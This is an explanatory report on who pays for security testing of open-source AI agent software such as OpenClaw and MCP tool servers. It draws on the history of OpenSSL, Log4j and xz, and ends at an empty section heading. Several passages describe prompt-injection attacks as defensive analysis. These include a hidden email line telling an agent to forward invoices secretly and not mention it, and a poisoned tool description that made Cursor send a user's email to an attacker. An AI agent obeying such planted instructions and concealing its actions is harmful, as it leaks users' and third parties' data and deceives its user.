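# Who pays for security testing of open-source AI agent software

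## What is open-source agent software, and what does testing it involve?

Open-source agent software is free code that anyone may read, copy and change. It is used to run agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, reading files or sending messages, instead of only writing text. Security testing means looking for flaws that an attacker could use to misuse these programs. Many companies depend on this code, but none of them has to pay for testing it, and its maintainers often work unpaid.

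An agent usually runs on components from several authors. The main one is an agent framework, the library or application on which developers build an agent or users run one. LangChain is a library, while OpenClaw is an application that users install on a computer and message through Telegram, Discord or another messaging service. The framework connects to tool servers, which are programs that offer the agent tools or data, such as access to a mailbox. The connection usually uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which took over the standard a year later, developers had by then published more than 10,000 MCP servers. MCP was designed to encourage this, as the first design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that servers should be "extremely easy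 to build". Users can also add skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that give an agent a new ability. They find skills and servers in registries, which are public catalogues such as ClawHub, which distributes skills for OpenClaw.

### One email, followed through the software

Suppose a user asks an OpenClaw agent to summarise the latest email from a supplier. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) explains that at the start of the session, before the model receives this request, the framework loads the user's skills into the context window and treats them as trusted instructions. The context window is the text the model reads before each reply. The framework also collects a list of tools from each connected server. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs, and the model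 relies on the descriptions to choose a tool.

The framework checks that the sender is on its list of permitted people, then passes the message to the model, which may be Claude, GPT or one that the user runs at home. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request for the supplier's newest message. The mail server fetches that message with the user's credentials and returns the text. The framework adds the text to the context window, alongside the user's request, the skills and the tool descriptions.

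In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. For example, the email could contain a line in white type on a white background telling the agent to forward all messages about invoices to a specified address and not mention it. If the model acts on that line, it issues a second tool call, and the mail server sends the messages as it would for any other request, without any program malfunctioning. An approval dialog might have stopped the second call, but the Model Context Protocol guide to servers leaves such dialogs to each application.

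### Ordinary flaws and flaws specific to agents

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which marks the visitor's text as data so that the database never executes it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that language models allow no equivalent protection, because a model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it and enforces no boundary between instruction and data. He therefore advises limiting the damage an attack can do. An agent that reads email from strangers should not have access to privileged tools while it does so. If the agent in the example had been unable to send mail, the hidden line would have had no effect.

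Attackers can also hide instructions in tool descriptions. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) connected the coding agent Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server whose only tool added two numbers. The tool's description contained a false technical note saying that all email must go to a certain address. Cursor then sent the user's email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack didn't require Cursor to run the adding tool. A server's owner can also change a description after the user has approved it. If an agent has long-term memory, a hostile instruction saved to a memory file returns in every later session.

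The same email request also passes through a lot of conventional code, which can have conventional flaws. If a tool server lacks authentication, anyone who can reach it can call its tools. In a command injection, a program inserts outside text into a system command, which lets an attacker run their own commands. A dependency, meaning a package that the software imports, may contain a known flaw. The Model Context Protocol security guidance is mostly about flaws like these. In OpenClaw, for example, some messaging connectors identified permitted senders by details that people could change on the messaging platform, and the filter for dangerous commands matched them by their spelling, which attackers could vary.

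Some flaws belong to both groups. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists a case in ios-simulator-mcp, a tool server for a phone simulator, which passed the model's output to a system command without sanitizing it. An attacker needed prompt injection to influence the output and command injection to exploit it, and a maintainer could fix only the command injection.

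Ordinary software flaws outnumber prompt injection in the published records. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 security advisories (records of reported or confirmed flaws) about OpenClaw by the component affected. Just over half involved the gateway, which routes messages between components, or the messaging connectors. The distribution of skills and plugins accounted for 6.0%, and the context window, where prompt injection happens, for 2.3%. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin studied 342 Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) and found access-control weaknesses most often, at 35.3%. Injection made up 16.7%, but that category combines prompt injection with ordinary failures to check input. The two kinds of flaw look more evenly divided in tool servers. Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 servers and found general vulnerabilities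 in 7.2% and poisoned tools in 5.5%, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026).

The 2.3% figure is a poor guide to risk because advisories mostly record patchable defects, and no patch to OpenClaw will stop a model from treating an email as an instruction.

### The kinds of test

The cheapest test is an automated scan, which checks code, tool descriptions or skills for known signs of danger. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) presents ClawAudit, a set of 77 search rules written for agent frameworks. These rules caught more of the known flaws in 446 OpenClaw advisories than generic rules did. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, looks for the agents, servers and skills on a user's machine and reads the tool descriptions for hidden instructions. It has to start local servers to get their tool descriptions,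 so scanning a hostile server runs that server's code. Snyk therefore recommends an isolated environment for servers the user does not trust. Scanners differ widely in accuracy, and none can determine from source code alone how an operator has configured a running server.

Some tests require sending requests to a live service. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) did this with tool servers on the public internet. One test tried to make a server contact an internal address where a cloud provider keeps credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which indicated that the server had tried to connect.

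In a short manual review, a specialist reads selected parts of the code for a few days. People can spot logic errors that no scanner has a rule for, such as trusting a sender name that can be changed. In a full audit, as CNCF's *When Policy meets Execution* (2022) describes it, independent experts examine a project's code, tools and practices and work with the maintainers on fixes. The maintainers, who review changes to the project and release its versions, are typically not security experts, which a guest on OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2025) gave as a reason projects need outsiders. Auditors usually begin with a threat model, an account of who might attack the software and how, and use it to choose which code to read. Their time is still limited; the Eclipse Foundation reports that its auditors spent a fixed period on each project and reviewed selected parts. When SRLabs audited the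 OpenVPN networking software, it combined manual review with automated analysis and left its testing tools for the project to reuse.

Those tools included harnesses for fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program large amounts of malformed input and waits for it to crash or hang. A harness is the small program that connects the input generator to the code under test. Writing one used to require rare skill, but the security company Trail of Bits reports that an AI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, built a fuzzing campaign for the zlib compression library in a day, a job that once took skilled researchers weeks. Fuzzing suits the parsers and libraries underneath an agent, but it is little use against the hostile email, because the email is well-formed text that doesn't cause a crash.

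In adversarial testing, the tester runs the complete agent, plants hostile content where the agent will encounter it, and watches what it does. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) placed marked fake credentials in an agent's workspace, then searched nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages and logs, for the marks.

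A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. It can draw on many people with different skills and has no fixed end date. Which parts of the software get tested depends on what those people find interesting or lucrative. Someone at the project also has to read every report, including the invalid ones.

### From a reported flaw to an installed fix

After someone finds a flaw, several other people have to act before anyone is protected. The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. A study by Akhond and colleagues gives some idea of the labour involved. Two people read each of 358 issues labelled as security matters in OpenClaw's repository, and a third settled disagreements. They had to read all 358 to find the 180 that described a concrete security concern.

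A developer must then write a fix that does not break anything else, and a maintainer must review it, publish a new version and issue an advisory. Serious flaws may also receive a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The finder usually keeps the details private in the meantime; Padilla allowed 90 days. Finally, users have to install the new version. Invariant Labs recommends that users pin their tool servers to a known version so that nobody can change a tool's description without their knowledge, but users who do this also go without security fixes until someone checks and approves the update.

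New advisories can easily arrive before a project has finished patching earlier ones. People filed the 470 OpenClaw advisories within 75 days in early 2026, about six a day. In the last twelve days of February, 150 arrived while the project was still merging patches for the first 73.

Each step takes time, and many people and organizations can fund the work or do it themselves. Charitable and public funds sponsor audits. The companies and foundations behind a project can assign staff to testing or hire testers. Security companies scan agent software at their own expense and often sell a related product. AI labs can contribute money, engineers or credits for free use of their models. Governments can pay for testing or require it by law. Maintainers and independent researchers do much of the remaining work unpaid, and a company that installs the software can test its own copy.

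### Why a test of an agent is hard to finish

An agent's behaviour depends on things that do not come with its framework, so test results from one installation may not apply to another. By contrast, a compression library gives the same output for the same file on every machine, so examining one version tells a tester something about every copy of it.

The model is the most obvious of these. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran 330 attack cases against seven agent programs with up to four models each. In OpenClaw, attempts to plant hostile instructions in the agent's lasting files succeeded 64.7% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 54.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once such instructions were in place, they led to harmful actions in 44.7% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 72.0% with Gemini. These rates don't estimate everyday risk, because the study kept mainly cases in which an attack had already worked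 on a trial agent. Still, neither model was safer at both stages, which is a problem for anyone hoping to certify a framework with one "safe" model.

Testing the model alone is also not enough. Niu and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 70% of the time on OpenClaw but only 22% of the time on SeClaw, a hardened variant that also drops some features. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate stayed near 22% on every platform. Malicious plugins, which run inside the framework, succeeded every time on the unhardened platforms, whatever the model.

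An agent's permissions and environment matter as much. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and reached 78.6% by the 200th, so a tester learns little from one failed attempt. Security failures can also do more damage than before. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, which found that tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

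Other connected tools also complicate testing. In Invariant Labs' experiment, the email server was sound and the danger came from another connected server, so testing the email server alone would have found nothing wrong. Twenty servers make 190 possible pairs, not counting larger groups or the skills installed alongside them.

Test results also go out of date quickly, and can then overstate or understate the risk. The security firm Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases after 15 attempts and against the later Opus 5 in 2.0%, according to The Decoder. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of attacks from 2024, Li and colleagues recorded success rates of at most 1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the same models failed more than 60% of their newer planting cases in OpenClaw. A useful test report for an agent has to state the framework version, the model,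 the permissions and the connected servers. When a user changes any of these, someone has to decide whether to pay for the test again.

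## Why can widely used free software go untested?

An audit of a tool server can be worth many times its price, yet no one may be willing to buy it, because whoever pays for it cannot keep the benefit to themselves. Once a maintainer publishes the repaired version, every user can install it for free. Economists call something a public good when its supplier cannot exclude people who don't pay and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that security, like vaccination, is a public good, and that private organizations invest in it only until their own benefit equals their own cost.

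### The arithmetic of a shared audit

Suppose N companies use the same tool server, an audit of it costs C, and each company expects the audit to save it b. This saving is the reduction in the chance of a successful attack, multiplied by what an attack would cost the company. The audit is worthwhile for the group when N × b is greater than C. But a company deciding alone counts only its own saving, so it buys the audit only if b is greater than C.

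Suppose 1,000 companies use the server, an audit costs $40,000, and the resulting fixes would spare each company a 1% chance of losing $200,000. Then b, the expected saving per company, is $2,000. Together the companies would save an expected $2 million, fifty times the cost of the audit, but a company that bought the audit alone would spend $40,000 to save itself $2,000.

The companies could split the cost of the audit at $40 each. But a company that refuses still gets the repaired server if the others pay, and it keeps its $40. If enough companies free ride like this, the audit never happens. A conditional pledge is harder to exploit. Suppose the audit is worth $2,000 to each of forty companies, and each promises $1,000 on condition that all forty pay. Each gains $1,000 and knows that backing out would end the audit. But somebody has to find the forty companies, convince them that the audit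 is worth that much to each, and keep them from waiting for another forty to pay.

The weakest part of this argument is b, which nobody can observe directly. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, recalls an objection that the security researcher Eric Rescorla raised in 2004: if software contains a great many flaws, removing one of them changes very little. In 2001 the computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, had put numbers on a similar worry. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing, on average, to show itself. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with ten million hours finds thousands, but has only about a 1% chance of having found that particular bug. (Anderson's paper has 10%, which doesn't follow from its own rates.)

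Anderson thought testing could still help defenders if one fix removed many bugs at once, or if the part of the code that matters for security was small enough to search thoroughly. So an audit that leads a project to require authentication on every connection could prevent much larger losses for its users than one that corrects ten unrelated bugs in a large framework.

### Losses that fall on other people

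Anderson wrote mainly about a different problem, that the party able to protect a system is often not the one that suffers when it fails. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer was mistaken. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless until fraud became epidemic. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

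An externality is a cost that falls on a third party. Anderson quotes the economist Hal Varian's example that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computers, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson and Moore later compared insecure machines to air pollution, since the people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences.

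Agents that read email create the same problem. The invoices that a hijacked agent forwards may contain a supplier's prices and bank details, and the supplier had no say in which tool server its customer installed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that outsiders stand to lose a further $3,000 for each company that uses the server. The audit's total value then rises from $2 million to $5 million, but each company's own benefit, b, is still $2,000, so no company has any more reason to buy the audit.

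The server's authors usually don't bear the loss either. Meyers and Brackett (2024) point out in *O$$ Security* that most open-source licences supply the software "as is", which protects contributors from liability. Authors may also have good reasons to put speed ahead of testing. Anderson argues that when each new user makes a product more valuable, it is rational to release early and fix problems later, and to spare outside developers any security requirement that would slow them down. A protocol for connecting tools isn't much use until many tools support it, and MCP's principle that servers should be extremely easy to build fits this pattern.

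### A tested server looks like an untested one

Testing could still pay for itself if users could recognise tested servers and preferred them. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens to a market when buyers can't judge quality. In Anderson's retelling, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones (lemons) worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only lemons remain, and the price drops to $1,000.

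If users cannot tell audited software from unaudited software, an author who pays for an audit gains few extra users. Because the software is free, this reduces the reward for testing rather than the price.

The visible signs of quality seem to be poor guides to security. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, found that the correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its security findings was indistinguishable from zero. After allowing for other characteristics, though, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of stars was associated with 22% lower odds of a high-severity finding. Recent maintenance and the type of licence predicted little. The best predictors were the size and age of the code, with larger and older projects faring worse.

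Many companies choose open-source software partly by how active or popular it is. *The State of Global Open Source 2025* (Gerosa and Lawson, 2025) reports a Linux Foundation survey with 851 responses about open source in general. Before adopting a component, 44% of organizations checked how active its community was and 31% used automated security testing. Among organizations with fewer than 250 employees, 58% checked community activity and 44% checked ratings or statistics. Only 16% of them used automated tools, compared with 47% of organizations with at least 10,000 employees. Some people choosing software may not know what to look for. In interviews for *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), even participants with experience in security or development had limited awareness of the dangers of tool descriptions and injected instructions.

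A trustworthy label would help, but the official MCP Registry does not supply one. It verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, and leaves security scanning to other registries. Under its *Moderation Policy*, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Labels can also go out of date as servers change. According to *Same Name, Different Server*, half of the servers with more than one version changed their advertised description, packages or network address between versions, and 370 moved to a different host while keeping their names.

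Buyers also don't agree on which label they would trust. When Gerosa and Lawson asked survey respondents which certifications or assurances would make an organization more likely to adopt open-source software, no option got more than 25%, and 28% didn't know.

Who pays the certifier also matters. Anderson compares the Orange Book, under which the US government evaluated products it meant to use itself, with the later Common Criteria, under which the vendor hires the evaluator. A vendor can then choose the evaluator who asks the fewest questions.

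Sistany adds that cheap AI-assisted searching has made the imbalance between sellers and buyers worse. An unfixed flaw used to be one that nobody had found. Now the seller has often found it, recorded it and decided to ship anyway, while the buyer knows nothing about it. He proposes measuring remediation coverage, the number of flaws fixed before a release divided by the number identified, but concedes that sellers could manipulate it. For example, a company that identifies 100 flaws and fixes 60 scores 60%. If it narrows its scan, identifies only 65 and fixes the same 60, it scores 92% for an identical product. He therefore wants companies to publish the scan's scope alongside the ratio.

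### Tests that stay inside one company

Large companies do test agent software before they use it. Pinterest requires every tool server, except one-off experiments, to have an owning team and pass security and legal reviews before production use, according to a company post quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026). Microsoft keeps an internal catalogue of trusted servers. Such a catalogue shows employees what they may install, but other companies considering the same servers have to repeat the vetting.

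Repeated private reviews can cost more than the shared audit that nobody would buy. In the invented example, suppose a company could get the whole $2,000 benefit from a narrower private review costing $1,500, for a net gain of $500. If 300 companies each order one, they spend $450,000 in total, more than eleven times the price of the shared audit, and the other 700 companies are no safer.

Some repeated testing is unavoidable because each company has its own model, permissions and connected servers. But a server's code needs examining only once per version. Companies still hold back from sharing their results, partly because sharing takes staff time and may reveal what they run. In Gerosa and Lawson's survey, fear of leaking intellectual property was one of the two most common barriers to contributing to open source, at 33%.

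Companies also duplicate repairs. The New Stack's *The Linux Foundation reveals the “ugly” secret* (2026) describes a survey in which 45% of organizations kept private forks (their own modified copies of open-source components), with an average of 86 each. Companies keep forks for many reasons, but a security fix that stays in a private fork protects only the company that keeps it.

Some companies do publish security lessons for others to use. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (Rosenzweig, Virulkar and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes what the security team at the payments company Block learned from building tool servers. General lessons like these can make new servers safer, but they don't show whether a particular server is safe to install.

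### What companies gain from open source and what they put in

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou of Harvard Business School estimated the value of widely used open-source software in a paper whose abstract Willison (2025) quotes. The supply-side value, roughly the cost of writing the software again once, is $4.15 billion. The demand-side value, which reflects the number of companies that would each have to replace it, is $8.8 trillion. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the demand-side value and attributes 96% of it to about 3,000 programmers. The demand-side estimate is about 2,100 times the supply-side one, which gives some idea of how large N can be. Neither estimate measures b, because the cost of replacing a program doesn't indicate how much an audit of it would save.

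Companies give back more than the free-rider argument might suggest. GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers surveyed organizations about their contributions to open-source software. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024) extrapolates from the answers to a worldwide total of $7.7 billion a year, with a plausible range of $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion. Among respondents, 86% of the value was employees' working time.

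These totals are uncertain. The 47 organizations that stated their hours directly reported labour worth $9.1 million in total. The researchers preferred to multiply the number of contributing employees by the share of their time spent on open source. This gave $1.45 billion for 112 organizations, roughly half of it from one respondent.

Little of what organizations contribute to open-source code seems to go into security audits. Cybersecurity audits made up 6% of the kinds of code contribution that organizations reported, compared with 19% each for bug reports and new features. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) describes the same 6% as the share of organizations that consider comprehensive audits a priority. Under either description, the 6% is not a share of spending, and the survey gives no dollar figure for security testing.

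Funding is also concentrated in a few organizations. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, many of whose projects rely on volunteers, took in $2.4 million.

It is uncertain whether general funding improves security. Meyers and Brackett compared funding with security practices across the 1,000 most downloaded packages in two programming ecosystems, and their answer to whether more money means better security was "kind of". Funded projects tended to follow better practices, as did projects with more separate funders, but the correlation was moderate and the data came from a single point in time. Well-run projects may simply be better at attracting money.

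### Who pays anyway, and what they leave out

A company will pay for a whole audit if it would save more than the audit costs. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same software, and a $40,000 audit would save the largest one $60,000. That company would buy the audit, and the other 999 would benefit without paying. Now suppose a second $40,000 audit would save the largest company $30,000 and the others $1,000 each. It would save the group over $1 million in total, but no company would buy it because each would save less than it costs. Several large users may also each wait for another to act, as happened with the OpenSSL library before the Heartbleed flaw was found.

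The Linux Foundation (2026) argues that contributing to open-source software is profitable even for a single company. In its survey of more than 500 IT leaders, organizations got back two to five times what they put in, and 66% said maintainers responded faster to security issues reported by contributors. If so, free riding is often a mistake, and some companies would pay for testing once they understood the returns.

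The estimate deserves some caution, however. Boysel, who worked on the underlying model, said in a panel discussion reported by The New Stack that it infers the return from companies' behaviour, on the principle that their choices reveal what they value. The model therefore largely assumes that contributing was worthwhile for the companies that did it, and it provides little evidence about those that did not. In separate research on GitHub projects, Boysel found that free riding remained prevalent and that dominant contributors crowded out outsiders, so a large company's spending may partly replace other people's work.

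Projects can also sell services that only paying customers receive. According to Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, the curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer program, announced that it would stop accepting vulnerability reports during July 2026 but would still handle emergencies for customers with a support contract. This gives companies a selfish reason to pay for a maintainer's time. It works best for projects that already have customers who need urgent help, and most small tool servers don't have any.

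Sellers of related products pay for checks that protect their sales. Docker, which sells tools for packaging and running software, ties each server it builds for its MCP catalogue to a specific version of the code and uses AI agents to review updates. Security companies scan agent software for free partly as marketing. These companies have little reason to check servers their customers don't use. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that attention driven by marketing will be temporary and will leave maintainers with more reports to check but no more money for the work. The paper proposes that companies analyse the components they depend on and send the projects finished patches, and that everyone judge such work by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

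Researchers often test software to build their reputations, which draws them to new kinds of attack and well-known targets. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that only 1.4% of MCP repositories dealt with security or privacy. Most of those concerned general-purpose tools, and few concerned sensitive fields such as finance and biomedicine. The count misses tests that people ran without publishing a repository, but it suggests where public attention goes. A paper that demonstrates a new attack on a popular agent will find more readers than one reporting that the latest version of an invoicing server has no serious flaws, even though the second would be more useful to a company about to install that server.

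## What do OpenSSL, Log4j and xz show about paying for shared software?

Companies relied on free libraries long before AI agents existed. Thousands used OpenSSL, Log4j and xz, but very few contributed anything before each library had a security failure that made the news. After the first two failures, large companies promised money. The amount that arrived and what it paid for give some idea of what to expect if a popular agent framework fails in the same way.

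### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts traffic between computers, for example between a browser and a bank's website. In April 2014 its developers fixed a flaw called Heartbleed. A computer on an encrypted connection can send the other end a short "heartbeat" message and state its length, and the other end sends the same text back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014) notes that OpenSSL's small team fixed the flaw surprisingly fast after learning of it.

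Steve Marquess, who ran the OpenSSL Software Foundation to raise money for the project's developers, described the project's finances that month in a post that Zeus News reproduces. The foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would pay for about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time to look after more than half a million lines of code. The foundation earned most of its income from support contracts and from consulting at $250 an hour, but it never took in more than $1 million in a year.

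Its customers mostly paid for things they needed themselves, such as a new feature or a version for unusual hardware. Marquess wrote that, with very few exceptions, their contracts did not cover code review, refactoring or security. US Defense Department agencies had spent substantial sums over a decade to get OpenSSL code validated under FIPS 140-2, a government encryption standard, but in his view that work did nothing to improve OpenSSL's overall quality. As the free-rider argument predicts, customers rarely bought the review that would have benefited all of them.

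Extra money would not have fixed this quickly, because the project was also short of people. The foundation held about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody had time to work on. Stephen Henson was the only team member without another regular job, and Marquess thought the project needed at least six people working full time. Some years earlier, Marquess had been shocked to learn that his own income as an ordinary defence consultant was more than five times Henson's. In the week after the news broke, roughly two hundred people donated about $9,000 in total, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10.

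A better-funded project might still have missed the bug. The programmer who wrote the faulty code had co-written the heartbeat specification, and the OpenSSL team had reviewed the change. Academics and security researchers had been studying the library for years, and finding such a flaw would have made any of them famous, but it took two years for Google and the security company Codenomicon to find it.

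### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation created a shared fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* lists the fund's uses, including fellowships that would let key developers work full time, security audits, test equipment and travel. The first grants went to OpenSSL, OpenSSH (which lets administrators log in to remote machines) and the Network Time Protocol (which keeps computer clocks accurate). According to the Linux Foundation, OpenSSL got two full-time developers, and the Open Crypto Audit Project got money to audit OpenSSL's code. The developers were Henson and his colleague Andy Polyakov. The fund also enabled the OpenSSL team to hold its first meeting in 15 years.

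The sums were small for the companies involved. eWeek (2015) reported about $5.5 million in commitments over three years and named fifteen backers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Facebook. That averages about $1.8 million a year, or at most about $120,000 per company, roughly one engineer's salary.

The Initiative's steering committee later renewed annual grants to OpenSSL, OpenSSH, the time-keeping software NTPd and the encryption program GnuPG, for both developers and audits. But a developer whose grant comes up for renewal every year can't count on the income. The fund also had to guess which software would matter next. Its first grants covered encryption, remote login and timekeeping, but the next two famous failures were in logging and compression.

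### Log4j and the $150 million plan

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record what they do. It belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, which supplies legal and technical services but does not pay people to write code. Volunteers maintained it around their day jobs. Ralph Goers, one of the main developers, worked full time as a software architect and had only a few sponsors on GitHub.

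In 2013 the Log4j project accepted a feature that let the software look up information on another computer when a log message contained a certain expression. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw that let anyone who could get such an expression into a log make the program using Log4j download and run their code. In Minecraft, typing a line into the chat was enough. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) also lists Twitter, the Steam game store and the data-processing systems Hadoop and Spark among the software the flaw could have affected. As with the hidden line in the supplier's email, text that should have been data acted as an instruction. But Log4j's maintainers could remove the feature, and they published four releases in about three weeks to deal with this flaw and related ones.

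The Linux Foundation had already started an industry fund, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), in 2020. In October 2021, two months before Log4Shell, it announced $10 million in new commitments. Its seventeen leading members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. According to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments* (2021), the money would support tools, training, research and better ways of reporting flaws. These could help many projects a little, but none gave Log4j's maintainers time to examine how an attacker might use an eight-year-old feature.

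After Log4Shell, the White House met with companies to discuss open-source security. At a second meeting in May 2022, OpenSSF presented a ten-part plan that would cost about $150 million over two years. The plan included training, digital signatures for software releases, an emergency team to help projects under attack, and yearly code reviews of up to 200 of the most critical components, with money to fix the problems found. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged more than $30 million, about a fifth of the total, according to OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released* (2022).

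In an informal poll mentioned in the same announcement, OpenSSF's stakeholders put their existing spending on open-source security at over $110 million, with nearly a hundred full-time staff. That is more than $1.1 million per person, so either most of the money was spent on something other than these employees or the respondents were counting different things.

### What happened to the pledges

The plan did not reach its target in the period for which there are good records. Early in 2023 Brian Behlendorf, then OpenSSF's general manager, described the $150 million as a "true north" that a group had worked out in about three weeks. He explained in TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023) that the $30 million consisted of pledges, and that the companies expected OpenSSF to develop proposals before they paid. He had hoped that new kinds of funders,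 such as insurers selling cyber policies, would join, but such deals took a long time.

OpenSSF also had trouble deciding what to spend money on. In October 2022, five months after the announcement, its board was still discussing how to reach consensus on the plan, according to OpenSSF's *Minutes of Governing Board* (2022). The following month the members considered four purposes for the organization. They put secure development tools first and education second, while funding projects and responding to emergencies would happen "in a more opportunistic manner". In December the board failed to agree on a budget that would have spent part of OpenSSF's accumulated surplus, with one director opposed and three abstaining. One participant said companies found it easier at the time to give things other than money. By March 2023 staff were looking for ways to speed up spending on the plan.

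The minutes give no total for what companies paid in or what OpenSSF spent under the plan. The closest figures are for Alpha-Omega, OpenSSF's grant-making project, which raised $7.5 million in 2022 and gave out about $2 million that year. In 2023 it gave just over $2.8 million to eight organizations and also paid for an audit of OpenSSL, according to Alpha-Omega (2024). The grants for the two years total less than $5 million, and it is unclear how much of Alpha-Omega's money came from the $30 million in pledges.

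OpenSSF conceded in its *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023) that turning the plan into action had "faced headwinds". The emergency team was still a proposal, and some of the education work had no funding. The plan had envisaged up to 200 reviews a year, and the brief names six audited components as examples, including slf4j, another Java logging library. OpenSSF reported more progress on tools. Its free signing service had recorded signatures for over 17,000 projects, and more than 20,000 developers had enrolled in its security courses. Shared tools were easier for OpenSSF to deliver than reviews of individual projects, perhaps because no one had to choose which projects to fund.

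### The xz backdoor

Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of programs for compressing files. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. In 2022 several strangers complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and should let somebody else take over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby project.

A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful patches since late 2021. Collin gradually gave Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Tan was publishing releases. In February and March 2024, Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. The strangers who had put pressure on Collin were probably part of the same operation. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March after noticing that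 logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then the two versions had mainly reached test and fast-updating editions of Linux, so most servers never received them.

The xz backdoor worked through OpenSSH, one of the first programs the Core Infrastructure Initiative had chosen to fund. OpenSSH's developers hadn't chosen to use xz, a small unfunded library, but some Linux systems modified OpenSSH in a way that caused it to load xz. Years of support for OpenSSH, an obviously critical program, did not protect it from the backdoor in xz.

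An audit of xz in 2023 would have found no backdoor, because Tan had not added it yet. A reviewer who read the public code in March 2024 could still have missed how the backdoor worked, because Tan had put the script that activated it only in the downloadable release files. A salary for Collin, or a colleague whose identity an employer had checked, would have been more useful than an audit. Funding could also have made things worse, because a sponsor looking for the most active maintainer of xz in 2023 might well have chosen Tan.

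Domenech Burin presents xz and Log4j as examples of what under-maintenance can cause. The link is direct for xz, since Tan relied on Collin's exhaustion, but it is more of a guess for Log4j, because well-paid programmers also add features that turn out to be dangerous. The Linux Foundation later announced $12.5 million in grants from leading organizations for open-source security in general, more than twice what companies had committed to the Core Infrastructure Initiative by 2015.

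### Do funded projects have better security?

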